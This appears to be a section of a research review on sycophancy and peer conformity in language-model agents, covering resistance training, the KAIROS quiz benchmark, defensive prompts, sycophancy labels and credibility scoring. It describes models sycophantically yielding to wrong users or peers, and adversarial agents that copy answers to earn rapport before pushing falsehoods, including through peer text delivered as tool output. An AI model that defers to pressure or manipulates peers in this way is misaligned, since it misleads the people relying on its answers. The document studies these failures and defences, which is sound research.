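Later work supports the idea but has found it harder to carry out. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) used a similar mixture of good and bad persuasion. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion rose from 4.21% to 76.54%. The paper reports that the model also became more open to corrections, unlike models given only prompts or only resistance training.

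Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, are less optimistic. They tested four small open models. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, and when it answered wrongly, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right answer. They then trained the models to resist the pressure, accept the evidence, or do both.

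The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B as changes in percentage points. A good remedy lowers the rate of giving in and raises the rate of accepting evidence.

| Test | Resistance training: gives in | Resistance training: accepts evidence | Joint training: gives in | Joint training: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
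| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact-checking, resistance training prevented much more good updating than bad. Joint training avoided most of this loss, but it made the model give in more often on mathematics. Across the four models and four tests, joint training failed to improve both abilities in 7 of 16 cases. Three of those cases involved Qwen3-8B, which gave in least often before training (17% on average). Training Qwen3 to resist made it give in more often on all four tests, so training that helps models that give in easily may harm those that already resist well.

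Ma and colleagues found that the parts of the network behind good and bad updating overlap substantially. Shapira and colleagues also found an overlap, though a smaller one. This could explain why it is hard to suppress one behavior without the other. It is also a reason for caution about *Recovering Agentic Sovereignty* (2026), which proposes a remedy that doesn't require retraining. The model processes each prompt twice, once normally and once under exaggerated pressure to conform, and the difference between the two passes is used to estimate its conformity bias. Correcting for that difference could remove some good updating along with the bad.

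The follow-ups in Ma and colleagues' study came from a user, and the good ones contained a reference note. Evidence is usually harder to tell from pressure between peer agents, because a mistaken agent also gives reasons.

### A quiz with controlled peers

Song and colleagues built a benchmark, KAIROS, in which the other participants are peers. An agent takes part in a multiple-choice quiz with three to six others, whose answers the researchers write. They vary three things:

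- *Rapport* is the share of earlier rounds in which a peer gave the same answer as the agent, from 0% to 100%. The agent sees four earlier rounds.
- *Peer behavior* is what the peer does on the current question. It can repeat the agent's answer or oppose it. If the agent is right, an opposing peer picks either the most or the least plausible wrong option. If the agent is wrong, the opposing peer offers either another plausible wrong option or the correct one.
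- *Confidence* is how consistently the agent's model favours one answer when the researchers sample it repeatedly. They class each question as high or low confidence for that model.

The peers' answers depend on what the agent said when alone, so every model faces opposition to its own beliefs.

A shared history, or rapport, made agents more likely to follow their peers, and it did more to spread errors than to correct them. When Qwen2.5 14B was right and its peers backed the most plausible wrong answer, its resistance fell from 67.5% with no rapport to 54.0% with full rapport. When they backed the least plausible wrong answer, it fell from 73.6% to 51.2%. When the model was wrong and its peers gave the right answer, rapport raised utility only from 67.1% to 72.5%.

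An agent can reasonably place some trust in a peer that has often agreed with it, because two agents that keep reaching the same answer separately are probably both good at the task. But rapport in KAIROS measures agreement, not accuracy. An adversary that can see an agent's answers could copy them to earn full rapport, then use it to promote a falsehood.

### Prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning

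Song and colleagues compared prompting, supervised training and reinforcement learning as remedies on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts told the agent either to be confident and judge its peers critically, or to reflect on its answer and revise it. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce short correct answers to quiz questions with peers present. In reinforcement learning, it attempted each question eight times, and training favoured the attempts that did better than the rest.

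These are the average accuracies across four kinds of question, with the best version of reinforcement learning:

| Training | Alone | With peers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 52% | 5 points |
| Supervised | 54% | 45% | 9 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 66% | 61% | 5 points |

Supervised training made the agents too ready to follow others. It raised utility by about 7 points but lowered resistance by about 16. By the formula above, these changes lower the accuracy of an agent that starts at 57% by about 6 points, close to the 7 in the table. One likely reason is that the training examples contained only a final answer to imitate, with no reasoning that explained when the peers deserved trust.

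Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy, but agents still lost about as much accuracy to their peers as before. Most of the improvement came from answering the questions better in the first place. Including peers in the training did help agents handle them somewhat. On a set of hard reasoning puzzles, Qwen2.5 14B scored 86.5% alone, whether or not its training had included peers. With peers, it scored 82.3% if its training had included them and 73.1% if it hadn't. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) likewise reports that including peers' answers in training improved agents' accuracy at the end of a debate in seven of eight cases.

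The confidence prompt left accuracy with peers at about 52%, the same as no remedy. It could even be misleading, because it sometimes made a model look much better in solo tests. On mathematics problems, it raised Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy from 32% to 63% when the model was alone, but lowered it from 37% to 34% with peers. According to the later version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, larger models resist better and do benefit from prompts, while smaller ones need training.

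A listener can also fail to improve because its peers give it too little information. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) points out that an agent that sees only a correct solution doesn't learn which of its own steps was wrong, and proposes that agents give one another specific feedback on their errors. This might raise utility without making agents more compliant.

### Limits of defensive prompts

Promising agents a payoff for correct answers had already failed to stop harmful flips in honest debates. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested prompts that warn an agent to resist its peers. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions it knew well after reading three other models argue for the same wrong option, and it switched to a wrong answer 76% of the time.

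The best of five defensive prompts cut this rate by 65 percentage points in the situation it was designed for, but by only 14–28 points in others. The way the software presented the peers' messages also made a large difference. The same text caused harmful flips in 98% of cases when it appeared as tool output or as something the model itself had written earlier. When the researchers made the peers' arguments nearly nonsensical, the rate fell to 30% for ordinary text in a user's message but stayed near 100% for tool output.

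A developer may therefore gain more from changing how the software delivers messages than from adding a warning. Summaries can also increase harmful flips. With the models' names removed, their arguments produced a harmful flip rate of 36%, and adding a line saying that all three perspectives agreed raised it to 81%.

One dissenting peer that argued for the right answer reduced harmful flips by 54–73 points, regardless of how the messages arrived. But nobody can supply such a peer without knowing the right answer. A dissenter appointed in advance would sometimes have to argue against a majority that was right. This test can't measure how much harm that would do, because it includes only questions whose answers the agent already knew.

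### Telling agents which peers are agreeable

A developer can give an agent information about its peers instead of changing the agent itself. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Too Polite to Disagree* with six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, four from the Qwen 2.5 family and two from the Llama 3 family. A user claimed that a wrong option was the answer to an exam question. Each agent judged the claim "correct" or "incorrect", then read the others' one-word verdicts and could change its own over several rounds.

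The researchers scored each model's sycophancy toward the user in three ways, using separate questions:

- The *base score* comes from before any discussion. One version is the share of questions on which a model endorses the user's option although it chose a different one when asked neutrally.
- The *discussion-based score* applies the same measure to the model's final answers in practice discussions.
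- The *dynamic score* starts at the base score and rises by 0.2 each time the model switches to the user's side during a discussion.

The software ranked the models and labelled each one "least sycophantic", "less sycophantic", "sycophantic" or "very sycophantic". Each agent read these labels, but not the numbers, next to its peers' verdicts, along with an explanation of what the labels meant and an instruction to take them into account.

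The base score, the simplest of the three, worked best. It raised the accuracy of the group's majority verdict by 10.5 percentage points, and by about 14 points when the researchers reused the scores on 15 new subjects. The smallest Llama model improved most, by 22%. The larger Llama model accounted for 21% of the smaller one's answer changes without labels, but only 10% with them.

The user was always wrong in these tests, so an agent that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show that agents learned to tell good advice from bad. The explanation of the labels also included the phrase "the user's incorrect stance", which may have revealed the answer. Random labels reduced sycophancy too, though generally by less than the real ones, so information about the peers probably accounts for only part of the gain. It is unknown how many helpful flips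 the labels would prevent when the user is right.

Qwen 14B agreed most with the user before discussion, yet it gained influence over three of its five peers when the agents saw labels based on the base score. It should have lost influence if the agents were simply discounting the most sycophantic peers.

### How much to discount an agreeable vote

Bayes' rule shows what an ideal listener would do with such information. Suppose an agent has no opinion on a user's claim and asks its peers. An independent peer judges such claims correctly 80% of the time. An agreeable peer sides with the user half the time without judging the claim, and otherwise judges as well as the independent peer.

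If the user is right, the agreeable peer agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the user is wrong, it still agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the user is right by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. It disagrees with probability 0.1 if the user is right and 0.4 if the user is wrong, so its disagreement divides the odds by 4.

| Peer | Effect on the odds if it agrees with the user | Effect if it disagrees |
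|---|---|---|
| Independent | × 4 | ÷ 4 |
| Agreeable | × 1.5 | ÷ 4 |

Suppose three agreeable peers say the user is right and one independent peer says the user is wrong. A majority vote would favor the user. If the agent treats all four peers as independent, the odds that the user is right are 4 × 4 × 4 / 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. With the discount, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 / 4 ≈ 0.84 to 1, or 46%, so the agent should lean slightly against the claim. If the agreeable peers are copies of one model, their votes should be discounted even more.

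A sycophantic peer's agreement with the user is weaker evidence, but its disagreement counts as much as anyone's. A label for the whole peer doesn't separate the two, so an agent that ignores everything from a "very sycophantic" peer will throw away some of its best evidence.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Does it need known correct answers? | Does it stop an adversary that behaves well at first? | Strongest models tested |
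|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to resist | No | Untested | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, with a user instead of peers |
| Balanced training | During training | Untested | A 70B model from 2024 |
| Reinforcement learning with peers | During training | Only slightly | Qwen2.5 14B |
| Sycophancy labels | Not in principle | Probably not | Qwen2.5 32B |

Kasprova and colleagues present it as an advantage that their scores need no answer key. But the scores do require a user who is reliably wrong, because otherwise a model would get a worse score for accepting a valid correction. Teaching an agent when to yield and when to hold also requires correct answers, but only during training. The agent can then apply what it learned to questions nobody has solved.

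An adversary that behaves well at first is hard for any of these remedies to counter. When its peers backed a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5 14B kept only 57.7% of its correct answers even after reinforcement learning, up from 54.0% before. Sycophancy labels may even help a lying agent, because one that keeps promoting its own falsehood against the user's view will look like the least sycophantic in the group.

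Keeping a record of each peer's conduct addresses this problem more directly. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) build up a credibility score for each agent from its past contributions, and report that this helps even when most of the agents are adversaries. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) combines such records with a check of every message, and argues that an agent that turns malicious will soon expose itself. But a record can lower trust in an agent only after its first lie, which may be all an adversary needs. Keeping a record also requires some way to judge past conduct. The trust weights that Abedini and colleagues tested in networks, for example, relied on questions with known answers.

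None of the studies of training or labels used a model close to the best of late 2026. Newer models may also differ in the correction they need. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 was reluctant to take good advice, and resistance training could worsen that reluctance. Training the more pliable Claude Sonnet 5 to accept advice could make it even easier to mislead.
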